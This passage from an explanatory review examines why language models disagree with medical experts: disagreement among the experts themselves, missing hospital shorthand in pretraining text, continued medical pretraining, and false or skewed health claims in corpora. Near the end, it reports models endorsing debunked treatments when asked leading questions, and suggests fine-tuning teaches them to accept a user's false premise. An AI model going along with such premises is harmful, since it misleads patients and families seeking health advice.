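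The result for genuine ambiguity is more surprising, and it may depend on the task. The physicians graded whether a reply met a criterion, not what to do for a patient. Two doctors who would treat the father differently could still agree that a reply admits the evidence is unclear. The estimate of 1.01 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect remains possible. The uncertainty labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty and the meaning of the text, as represented by a language model, explained almost none, so the source of most of the disagreement is unknown.

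### Psychiatrists rating mental health answers

In mental health, some disagreements between experts seem to be matters of principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each answer. They first spent 90 minutes practising and comparing scores, then each rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential for harm.

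Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, below the common 0.40 threshold for poor agreement. Ratings also varied more for answers about suicide than for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although consistent safety ratings matter most for suicide.

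The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveys the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said an answer earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. The third psychiatrist cared most about whether an answer would lead someone to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure.

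Jafari and colleagues argue that these differences reflect coherent clinical philosophies, not errors, and that more practice would not remove them unless someone gave up a defensible position. Their case is strong for boundaries, because the stricter psychiatrist stated a rule and almost always applied it. This disagreement is largely level noise, which was tiny in HealthBench. The HealthBench physicians checked specific criteria, while the psychiatrists had to set their own standards for broad qualities.

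The case is weaker for the other seven qualities. There were only three raters, they explained their approaches after rating the answers, and none rated an answer twice, so chance could account for some of the spread. The intraclass correlation also falls when the answers are similar in quality, because even small differences between raters then look large by comparison. On average, the ratings of an answer were only about half a point from their mean.

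Experts can agree much more when the rating form is more detailed. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each. The form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave a valid crisis line. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters, was 0.77, compared with a pooled figure of 0.15 for the three psychiatrists.

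The clinicians in this study all worked for one company, Spring Health, and received feedback on their consistency during the study, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared way of rating. They still weren't unanimous on a quarter of the ratings, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". How much experts disagree thus depends on the rating form, the training and the choice of experts as well as on the subject.

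### How closely could a perfect model agree?

If experts disagree, even a model that is always right will disagree with some of them. Suppose every question has a correct yes-or-no answer, and each expert independently gives it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 75 per cent of the time, p is about 0.85. A perfect model agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, so it would agree with any one of them only about 85 per cent of the time. For a model that is right with probability q, independently of the expert, the formula becomes qp + (1 − q)(1 − p):

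| Model's accuracy | Agreement with one expert |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 95% | 82% |
| 85% | 75% |
| 70% | 64% |

A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed this by simulating two annotators who followed the same rule but made random errors. A simple model trained on their labels reached a kappa of about 0.35 with them, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators, because the random errors largely cancelled out in training. The model's advantage could disappear when the annotators used information that it lacked.

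The worked example assumes that there is a correct answer, that the experts are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes only that one expert's being right does not make another less likely to be right. If two experts are equally accurate, their accuracy is then at most the square root of their agreement rate, or 87 per cent here. It could be much lower, because experts can agree on a wrong answer.

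An outdated guideline might lead every expert to the same wrong answer on 10 per cent of questions, with their errors independent on the rest. If two experts still agreed 75 per cent of the time, each would be right on only 75 per cent of all questions. A perfect model would then agree with one expert 75 per cent of the time, the same as a second expert would. A model that had learned the outdated guideline and got everything else right would agree 85 per cent of the time, so it would score higher on agreement than the perfect model despite being less accurate.

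### What a consensus hides

Researchers often compare a model with the average or majority view of a panel. This is a better standard than one expert's view because independent errors partly cancel out, but it also makes the model's score look higher. With the original assumptions, a perfect model would match a single expert 85 per cent of the time and the majority of three experts about 94 per cent of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns that a model can agree with averaged ratings more than two experts agree with each other, without being better than either expert.

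A fairer test also compares each expert with the rest of the panel. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), a model judging which of two answers was safer matched the majority of clinicians 71.6 per cent of the time, while an individual clinician matched the majority of the others 80.0 per cent of the time. Disagreement among clinicians accounts for most of the model's 28.4-point shortfall from 100 per cent, but leaves 8.4 points unexplained.

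Averaging also hides disagreement between experts. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 4 for boundaries and another gives it 2, the average is 3, the same as if both had thought the answer was middling.

Disagreement among experts can also make a weak model look nearly as good as an expert. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, tested models on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and compared them with three other radiologists. One task was to spot support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. On images where all five had agreed, the three radiologists matched the label 98 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 each matched it 72 per cent of the time. Where the five had split three to two, the radiologists matched the majority 67 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 did so 62 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 60 per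 cent. The gap of 26 points shrank to between 5 and 7 on these contested images, because nobody can reliably match a majority that might have gone the other way.

### Disagreement in one direction

Random differences between experts should produce disagreements in both directions. In the earlier example of 100 messages, only the model called the message urgent in 15 of the 20 disagreements. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time.

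*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) tests ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on unruptured brain aneurysms, which doctors may either treat or watch. The models agreed with a specialist team in 72 to 80 per cent of cases, which is about as often as two doctors might agree with each other. But ChatGPT recommended treatment significantly more often than the team under all four wordings of the prompt. Gemini did so only when the case was written in the third person, and Claude showed no significant tendency either way.

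Other models lean towards caution when they estimate risk or grade answers. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, a model rated patients as low risk much less often than intensive care specialists did. It wrongly gave that rating to fewer of the patients who later developed a dangerous loss of blood supply, but it raised more false alarms. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that a panel of models grading health assistants came within one point of clinicians' scores 79 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on which quality was graded. Clinicians came that close to one another 63 to 93 per cent of the time. The models were generally harsher than the clinicians, however, which the agreement rates do not show.

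A consistent difference between a model and one doctor or team may be ordinary level noise, because another hospital's team might also treat more aneurysms. Ruling this out requires comparing the model with several experts. Suppose five doctors each read the same 100 messages and call between 18 and 27 of them urgent. A model that flags 26 is stricter than most of the doctors but within their range, while one that flags 40 is outside it, even though it could still agree with each doctor on about three-quarters of the messages. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) recommends a similar approach, comparing a model with the range of expert opinions instead of a single reference.

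Models may also resemble one another more than they resemble doctors. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians and 12 models each chose what to do in 50 cases. Pairs of physicians agreed on 38 to 82 per cent of the cases, a model and a physician on 28 to 76 per cent, and pairs of models on 60 to 92 per cent. The method exaggerates the models' similarity somewhat, because each model's choice was its most common answer in ten attempts, while each physician answered once. But if the models were as varied as the physicians, they would probably not agree so often.

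Training might explain a model's divergence from experts only when the model makes errors on cases where experts agree, or has a lean that takes it outside the experts' range. Even then, other explanations are possible, since rewriting the aneurysm cases in the patient's voice alone removed Gemini's lean towards treatment.

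## What specialist knowledge is missing from pretraining text, and does adding it help?

One explanation for the mismatch is that models learn poorly what their pretraining corpus rarely mentions, and much of what specialists know seldom reaches the public web. Hospitals keep patient records private, and doctors pass on some of their skill at the bedside without writing it down. If this explanation is right, models should do worst on knowledge that public text seldom contains, and training them on the missing text should help. Both predictions hold fairly well for small facts, such as the meaning of an abbreviation, but the evidence is much weaker for clinical judgement.

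### Why models miss rare facts

Pretraining lowers the loss over the whole corpus, so facts that appear often have more influence on the weights. Raising the probability of the right next token from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the loss by about 2.3 each time the token comes up. The total reduction is about 230,000 for a fact that appears once in each of 100,000 documents, but only about 28 for a fact that appears once in each of 12. Models often fail to retain rare facts because they have a limited number of weights and because training on later text can undo what they learned from a single page.

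In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its pretraining corpus. For thousands of questions, they used software to count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when its corpus had around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when it had around 10,000.

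Accuracy depended more on how often the two names appeared together than on how often either appeared alone. When a pair appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the names no longer predicted accuracy.

The counts of relevant documents are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions. They found that 33 per cent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27 per cent contained only some useful information, and 40 per cent did not help.

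Questions about obscure things might also be harder in themselves. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered a second set of questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern. The models also stopped struggling with questions about obscure things when given a paragraph containing the answer. These questions were therefore not harder to answer from a text, although they might still be harder to answer from memory.

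To test more directly whether relevant documents improve a model's answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages. They grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but the two models differed little on questions that had had few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly anyway.

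This is good evidence that the model got its knowledge from the documents. However, the deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, so the second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The deleted pages would also have contained other facts about the same people and places. The experiment only removed text, so it could not measure how much a model gains when developers add documents about a rare fact.

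Collecting more web pages may not fill the gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public collections and found that the same trivia facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. (A rank correlation, here Spearman's, is 1 when two lists put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

Errors on medical facts also cluster around rare terms. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tested models on simple medical relationships and found the lowest accuracy, 0.41, for signs and symptoms. The failures included swallow syncope (fainting on swallowing) and asterixis (a flapping tremor of the hands). The study measured rarity by searching PubMed, an index of medical research, which only indirectly shows how rare a term is in a model's corpus.

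### Hospital shorthand as a test

Doctors write notes in a hurry, so a hospital note on the father with the weak arm might read "67M, HTN, R arm weakness x10 min, now resolved, AVSS". HTN means hypertension (high blood pressure), and AVSS means "afebrile, vital signs stable". Any hospital doctor would probably understand the line at a glance, but a model can understand it only if it has seen the abbreviations explained or can work them out from context.

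*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) uses such shorthand to study what models learn from public text. It also covers disputed health claims, but the shorthand is a cleaner test of missing knowledge because each term has a definite meaning and is easy to search for.

Jia and colleagues built a test called MedLingo from 3,317 discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. A program picked out strings that looked like abbreviations, and a filter removed ordinary English words. The researchers then chose 100 of the remaining terms, some common in the notes and some rare. They worked out each term's meaning from the notes, drafted a question about it with OpenAI's o1 and revised the questions by hand to avoid giving away the answer. Each model saw one worked example and then wrote out the meaning of the term. Three other models marked the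 answers, and the researchers settled the 4.6 per cent of cases in which the markers disagreed.

Jia and colleagues also used CASI, an older test with 5,887 usable examples covering 59 acronyms with 147 meanings. Its examples include a longer piece of the note, which can give the answer away. For instance, one mentions an "enterocutaneous fistula" and later an "EC fistula".

### How to count what a corpus teaches

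A simple search overstates how much a corpus has to teach about an abbreviation. "CA" can mean cancer or California, and a page may contain both "CA" and "cancer" without linking them. Jia and colleagues therefore made two estimates for each term:

estimate 1 = documents with the abbreviation and its meaning × share that use it in the medical sense

estimate 2 = all documents with the abbreviation × share that use it in the medical sense

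For each share, GPT-4o read a sample of up to 500 documents. The second estimate covers pages that use the abbreviation in a medical context without spelling it out. For MedLingo, the researchers kept the larger of the two estimates.

TIA (transient ischaemic attack) shows how this works, using invented numbers. Suppose 40,000 documents contain both "TIA" and the full name, and 480 of a sample of 500 use it medically. The first estimate is 40,000 × 0.96 = 38,400. Suppose 300,000 documents contain "TIA" with or without the full name, many of them as a woman's name, and 75 of a sample of 500 use it medically. The second estimate is 300,000 × 0.15 = 45,000, so the final count is 45,000.

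On CASI, Jia and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 between these counts and the accuracy of four models. They used only the first estimate there, because acronyms such as "AC" have so many other uses that the second was often zero. Raw counts, which include irrelevant pages, correlated less strongly with accuracy, at 0.44 to 0.66.

### What hospitals write and the web does not

Use in hospital notes told the researchers little about how often a term appeared in public text. Across the MedLingo terms, the rank correlation between use in the MIMIC-IV notes and relevant documents in Dolma, a public corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, was only 0.15. With 100 terms, a correlation that small could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Jia and colleagues chose the terms to vary in frequency, so the exact figure might change with another selection, but some of the differences are enormous:

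| Term | Meaning | Uses in hospital notes | Relevant documents in Dolma | Models with public corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTN | hypertension | 285,064 | 100,600 | all correct |
| GBM | glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 1,824 | 204,479 | all correct |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 | some correct |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 | all wrong |
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 | all wrong |
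| MMM | moist mucous membranes | 168,801 | 1 | all wrong |

AVSS appears 10,766 times in the notes, but Dolma has only 12 relevant documents, or about one for every 190 billion tokens. Neither C4 nor RedPajama, another public corpus, has any. GBM, a cancer, is comparatively common in the public corpora and rare in the notes. Researchers publish a great deal about it, but the hospital staff far more often had reason to record that a patient's eyes moved normally.

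The models with public corpora all failed on the same 18 terms and all succeeded on another 24. The hospital used the two groups about equally often, with a median of roughly 13,800 uses for the failed terms and 17,900 for the successful ones. In Dolma, the failed terms appeared in a median of 22 documents and the successful ones in 13,600. The models' results therefore followed the public counts much more closely than they followed hospital use.

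Many of the missing terms, including MMM, AVSS, HKS and EOMI, describe normal findings, which are seldom interesting enough for an article or forum post. The scarcity of such findings in pretraining text might help explain why the models overrate new facts in script concordance tests, but neither experiment tested this conjecture.

### Larger models need fewer examples

The amount a model learns from rare text also depends on its size. Four versions of Meta's first LLaMA model shared the same corpus, RedPajama in this study's account, and their scores on MedLingo rose with size:

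| Model | Accuracy on MedLingo |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 3.3 Instruct 70B | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 |

The common terms improved first and the rarer ones followed. On CASI, LLaMA 7B (7 billion weights) correctly read "PAC" as post-anaesthesia care 60 per cent of the time and LLaMA 65B 89 per cent, although the researchers estimated that the corpus held only 25 relevant documents. For many terms, then, the corpus already held enough examples, but the small model had not learned from them.

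Kandpal and colleagues were pessimistic about this route, estimating from the trend in BLOOM models that matching people on rare trivia would take more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) weights. Their estimate assumed a fixed corpus and training method, but later developers changed both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored 0.96 on MedLingo and was the only model tested that interpreted AVSS correctly. Anthropic does not publish its training corpus, so the result could come from the model's size, different text or fine-tuning. Claude was also one of the three markers, though people checked the cases where the markers disagreed.

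Hospital abbreviations therefore probably explain little of the gap between today's leading models and senior doctors. Abbreviations are a more serious problem for the small models that hospitals can run on their own computers without sending records elsewhere.

### What counting cannot show

A correlation between counts and accuracy does not show that the documents caused the accuracy. If they did, a model's accuracy should correlate most strongly with counts from its own training corpus, but Jia and colleagues did not find this. LLaMA 7B's accuracy correlated at 0.56 with counts from its own corpus, RedPajama, and at 0.64 with counts from Dolma. The researchers had lost access to RedPajama's search index and estimated part of its counts from the other corpora, which may have lowered the 0.56 figure. The corpora are also so similar that counts from any of them mostly measure how common a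 term is on the web.

Common terms may also be easier for other reasons. "Abx" for antibiotics and "subq" for subcutaneous contain pieces of the full word, while nothing in "HKS" suggests a heel or a shin. A few terms don't fit the pattern. All the models with public corpora got "RUQUS" (right upper quadrant ultrasound) right, although it appears in an estimated 18 documents, and all got "cc" for "chief complaint" wrong, despite an estimated 2,740. Models may also have lost marks because of the answer key, which gives "Tc" as tympanic membrane temperature, whereas clinicians often use it for the current temperature. Jia and colleagues did not repeat the retraining experiment, so the causal evidence still comes from trivia.

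Rarity and exposure are harder to separate for diseases, because common diseases are usually also written about more. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, found that systems scored 0.159 higher on less rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones when each disease counted equally. The gap was still 0.151 when the comparison included only diseases with the same number of cases in the study's collection. Unequal attention in the literature, as far as those case counts capture it, therefore explained little of the gap. But the researchers could not measure how often each disease appeared in the models' training text, and they do not claim to have separated rarity from exposure.

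Averages can also hide such failures. Neurofibromatosis type 1 made up 405 of the 1,167 cases in the less rare group, so a system that recognised this well-known disease would look good on the whole group. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes the same criticism of evaluation practice in general.

Knowing a term is also not enough to judge a case. A model might expand every abbreviation in the note about the father and still conclude that he can wait because his vital signs are stable. A doctor knows that AVSS is weak evidence about the risk of a stroke after a transient ischaemic attack, because temperature, pulse and blood pressure can be normal even when that risk is high. Counting the pages that explain AVSS cannot show whether a model has learned how much weight to give it.

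### Adding medical text

If missing text causes the failures, supplying it should reduce them. In continued pretraining, developers take an existing model and go on training it to predict the next token, this time on specialist text. Jia and colleagues compared several medical models with the general models behind them:

| Medical model | Added text | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
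| MeLLaMA 13B | Research articles and MIMIC hospital notes | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Meditron 7B | Research articles and clinical guidelines | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Meditron 70B | Research articles and clinical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Chatbot conversations, research articles, exam questions | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | Medical question-and-answer data | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Undisclosed | 0.64 | 0.64 |
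| OpenBioLLM 70B | Undisclosed | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Clinical Camel and MedAlpaca learned from their data through fine-tuning instead. MeLLaMA 13B gained 23 points and overtook Meditron 70B, a model five times its size. Its advantage was clearest on terms that are common in notes and rare online, which fits the explanation. However, MeLLaMA's training text included notes from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database the researchers used to build MedLingo, so its gain might be smaller on a test built from another hospital's notes.

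OpenBioLLM 70B answered three fewer questions out of 100 correctly than its base model, Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama 3 already handled much more of the jargon correctly than Llama 2 did. OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed the text they added, so it is unclear whether it contained anything about hospital shorthand that Llama 3 had not already learned.

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) got more discouraging results in an earlier comparison, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They tested each of ten medical models against the general model it was built from. Because they suspected that earlier studies had used prompts that favoured the medical models, they searched separately for each model's best prompt, trying up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples. They counted a win only when the difference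 was statistically significant.

With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.4 per cent of comparisons on medical knowledge questions, tied 49.4 per cent and lost 38.2 per cent. On questions about clinical notes, they won 26.7 per cent and lost 56.7 per cent. Two of the three sets of note questions in that comparison tested acronyms, and none of the ten medical models improved on one of these, CASI. When Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both members of each pair on the test's training questions, the medical models gained an average of 1.6 points on medical knowledge and showed no significant gain on clinical notes.

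These results suggest caution about the smaller gains on MedLingo, where every model received the same worked example. Some medical models may have gained because the extra training taught them to answer in the expected form. Jeong and colleagues raise this possibility for Clinical Camel, whose base model had not been trained to follow instructions and whose added data included conversations. Without worked examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel had a large lead on clinical notes, but the lead disappeared when the prompt included three examples.

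The 2024 comparison was also a poor test of whether hospital text helps, because the added text came mostly from research articles and exam-style questions, which the general models may already have seen. Journal articles seldom read like discharge notes, so adding more of them would do little for a model that doesn't understand the abbreviation "AVSS".

### Newer tests of continued pretraining

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, found clearer gains in German, a language with less medical text online than English. They filtered 7.3 million medical documents out of a large German web collection and continued the pretraining of three models. They then merged each result with its original version, blending the two sets of weights, to restore the ability to follow instructions. These are the average scores on four sets of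 medical exam questions:

| Model | Original | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The added text raised the two small models' scores by about 6 points each and the larger model's by 1.6, which is close to that score's statistical error. The text came from public web pages, some of which may already have been in the models' training data. Part of the gain may therefore have come from repetition and a higher concentration of medical text, which would help small models most.

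In a follow-up, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked what models learn first. They trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on the German text and tested each at 18 points during training. One test used exam questions. In the other, GPT-5-mini compared the models' written answers with the original model's and picked the better one.

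The written answers reached 90 per cent of their improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and the exam scores after 3.5 billion. Ratings of separate qualities suggest a reason, since clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early while factual accuracy kept rising until the end. If training stops early, a model can therefore write like a German doctor before its medical accuracy has improved much. The difference in timing is based on six models and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and no medical expert checked the answers.

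Doll and colleagues also gave the models 180 German questions from HealthBench, using marking rubrics that physicians wrote. This was the measure closest to expert judgement. Continued pretraining raised the final scores of only two of the eight models, the same two that gained most clearly on exam questions.

### Training on hospital records

Privacy rules make it difficult to add clinical notes to pretraining text. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) reports that most clinical models learn only from MIMIC and PubMed because hospitals cannot share their notes. Jiang and colleagues had access to records from NYU Langone, a New York hospital group they work with. They trained a family of models called Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of clinical notes and 627 billion tokens of web text.

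The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, return within 30 days, stay a long time, have other serious illnesses on record or have an insurance claim refused. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

Lang1's reading comprehension improved during pretraining, but its predictions stayed close to guessing, even though it was training on millions of notes like those in the test. The predictions became useful only after supervised fine-tuning on notes paired with what had happened to the patient. The 1-billion-parameter version then beat fine-tuned general models, including one 70 times its size, by 3.6 to 6.8 points. For predicting whether patients would return, pretraining still added 7 points when the researchers used all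 their fine-tuning data.

Pretraining on the notes therefore made later fine-tuning more effective but did not replace it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that predicting the next token does not teach a model to connect a note with an outcome weeks later. The untuned models, which were small, may instead have partly learned this connection but been unable to express it in the test's multiple-choice format.

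Specialist text also helped in other studies of hospital records. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 models on three tasks with clinical notes and found that small models pretrained on such notes matched or beat much larger general ones. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, turned coded hospital records into plain descriptions, continued a general model's pretraining on them and then fine-tuned it for each prediction. Both stages contributed to its performance. Performance fell substantially when they replaced the descriptions with bare codes, so the model also used what it had learned about medical words from general text.

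These tasks mostly measure how well a model extracts facts from notes or predicts recorded outcomes, such as whether an insurer refused a claim or a patient returned to hospital. Such outcomes do not necessarily reflect clinical judgement, because the insurer decides whether to refuse the claim and a patient may return for reasons that no doctor could have foreseen. A better score therefore does not mean that the model would agree more often with a doctor about what to do.

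### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some expertise may be missing from hospital records too. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), a report from a research summer school, applies this to language models, which can learn from text only what someone has put into words. A neurologist watching the father button his shirt might notice a slight clumsiness and become more worried without being able to say exactly why, and the note might record only "mild R hand weakness".

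There is little direct evidence about tacit knowledge in medicine. The idea that doctors rely on knowledge nobody has written down is plausible but hard to test, because researchers cannot search a corpus for it. A model may fail to match a doctor because it lacks tacit knowledge, because it lacks ordinary facts, or because the doctor saw something that was not in the model's input. Separating these explanations would require giving the doctor and the model exactly the same written case, but that would also remove much of what tacit knowledge is supposed to draw on.

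Some expertise has not been written down but could be. For example, the strictest psychiatrist in the study of mental health answers could state the rule behind the low marks for boundaries, and a developer could add such a rule to a rubric or a set of training examples.

Experts' decisions may reveal some of the remaining missing knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer the knowledge behind experts' decisions and describe it in words that help novices. The work is about expertise in general, and its success does not establish that the method would work in clinical care. Recorded medical decisions could also produce misleading descriptions, because they depend on more than medical opinion.

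## How do false or skewed claims in pretraining text reach a model's answers?

A pretraining corpus can also cover a medical subject at length but inaccurately. Some pages contain claims that experts reject, others repeat advice that doctors have since abandoned, and the corpus may mention some groups of patients far more than others. Pretraining teaches a model to predict all of this text, whether or not it is true. Experiments confirm that changing the text can change the model, but it is harder to measure how many of a model's errors come from the false claims already on the web.

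### Counting the pages that support a false claim

Besides hospital shorthand, Jia and colleagues studied 12 disputed or debunked health claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. For each claim, they searched for documents that contain both key terms and kept up to 100 in which the terms appear within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o then judged whether each document supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. The share of support leaves out documents that did neither:

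share of support = supporting documents / (supporting + opposing documents)

These are some of the results for Dolma:

| Claim | Share of support | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy, a strict diet, treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
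| Chelation, a treatment for metal poisoning, treats cancer | 20% | 780 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from research journals. Developers could filter out such sites, but they would also lose useful text. For example, commercial health sites supplied seven of the 12 documents in Dolma that explain the abbreviation AVSS.

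Three of the models that Jia and colleagues tested have public corpora: OLMo, Alpaca and Flan T5. None of them denied the claims about fluoride and magnets, which have the highest shares of support. The share may matter more than the number of documents. Dolma has about 140 times as many pages linking vaccines to autism as pages promoting magnets for arthritis, but most pages that take a side on vaccines reject the link. A model trained on these pages would therefore predict a rebuttal after a mention of vaccines and autism, and an endorsement after a mention of magnets and arthritis.

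The evidence for this is weak. A model's tendency to endorse a claim had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the claim's share of support and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With 12 claims, either figure could easily be due to chance.

### How the question changes the answer

Jia and colleagues asked the three models above and Llama 3.1 Instruct about each claim in two ways. They asked directly whether there was any evidence for it, and they asked leading questions that assumed it was true, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" Each kind of question received 48 answers. The models supported the false claim in 10 per cent of answers to direct questions and 31 per cent of answers to leading ones, and denied it in 85 and 54 per cent respectively.

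For example, all four models answered the direct question about chelation and cancer correctly. But when the question assumed that the treatment works, Flan T5 stated that doctors use it for cancer. Alpaca and Llama 3.1 hinted at possible benefits before mentioning the lack of evidence.

The weights were the same for both questions, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. The wording may determine which part of the corpus the model's answer resembles. Pages about whether a treatment works usually weigh the evidence, while pages about how it works usually assume that it does. The daughter might get a similarly skewed answer if she asked why her father's brief weakness was harmless instead of whether it was.

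*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. In a collection of news articles whose events were labelled true or false, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were spread at random. After one false statement, another is therefore more likely, and a model can lower its loss by learning this pattern. However, the articles were not about health, and false events were rare.

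Fine-tuning is another possible cause, because it can teach a model to go along with a user's false premise. All four models were fine-tuned, and the experiment did not include their base models, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Medical models did not clearly do better, supporting the false claims in 17 per cent of answers to direct questions and 27 per cent of answers to leading ones.

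### Which patients the corpus mentions

A corpus of true statements can also mislead a model if it mentions some groups of patients much more often than others. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem, counted how often 89 diseases appear near words for gender, race and ethnicity in The Pile, a public corpus of 825 gigabytes. It then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease usually belong to a particular group. For 15 of the diseases, it also compared the results with official American health statistics.

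White people were the racial group most often mentioned with 87 of the 89 diseases. In the official statistics, Indigenous people often had the highest rate.

Chen and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on The Pile, tau between the models' rankings and the real rates was close to 0. The models' rankings were usually closer to the counts from The Pile, especially for gender. But the counts explain only part of the models' behaviour, since the group a model ranked first often differed from the one mentioned most in The Pile, and larger models' gender rankings generally matched the counts less closely.

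The comparison with real rates also has a weakness, because a group with a lower rate can have more patients. Suppose 8 per cent of a group of 200 million people have a disease, and 14 per cent of a group of 3 million. The larger group then has 16 million patients and the smaller one 420,000. A model that assigns a high probability to patients "usually" belonging to the larger group is right, but a ranking by rate would count this as an error. This matters little for gender, because the groups are of similar size, and the models' rankings were unrelated to the real rates for gender too.

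None of the further-trained versions of Llama 2 70B came closer to the real disease rates than the base model. Those trained with SFT or DPO ranked the racial groups in nearly the same order as the base model. The chat version, trained with RLHF, and Meditron, which had continued pretraining on medical text, changed the order noticeably. Chen and colleagues suspect that the pretraining mixture matters more than the fine-tuning. But general-purpose feedback probably contains little about disease rates, so these results do not show that feedback on that subject would fail.

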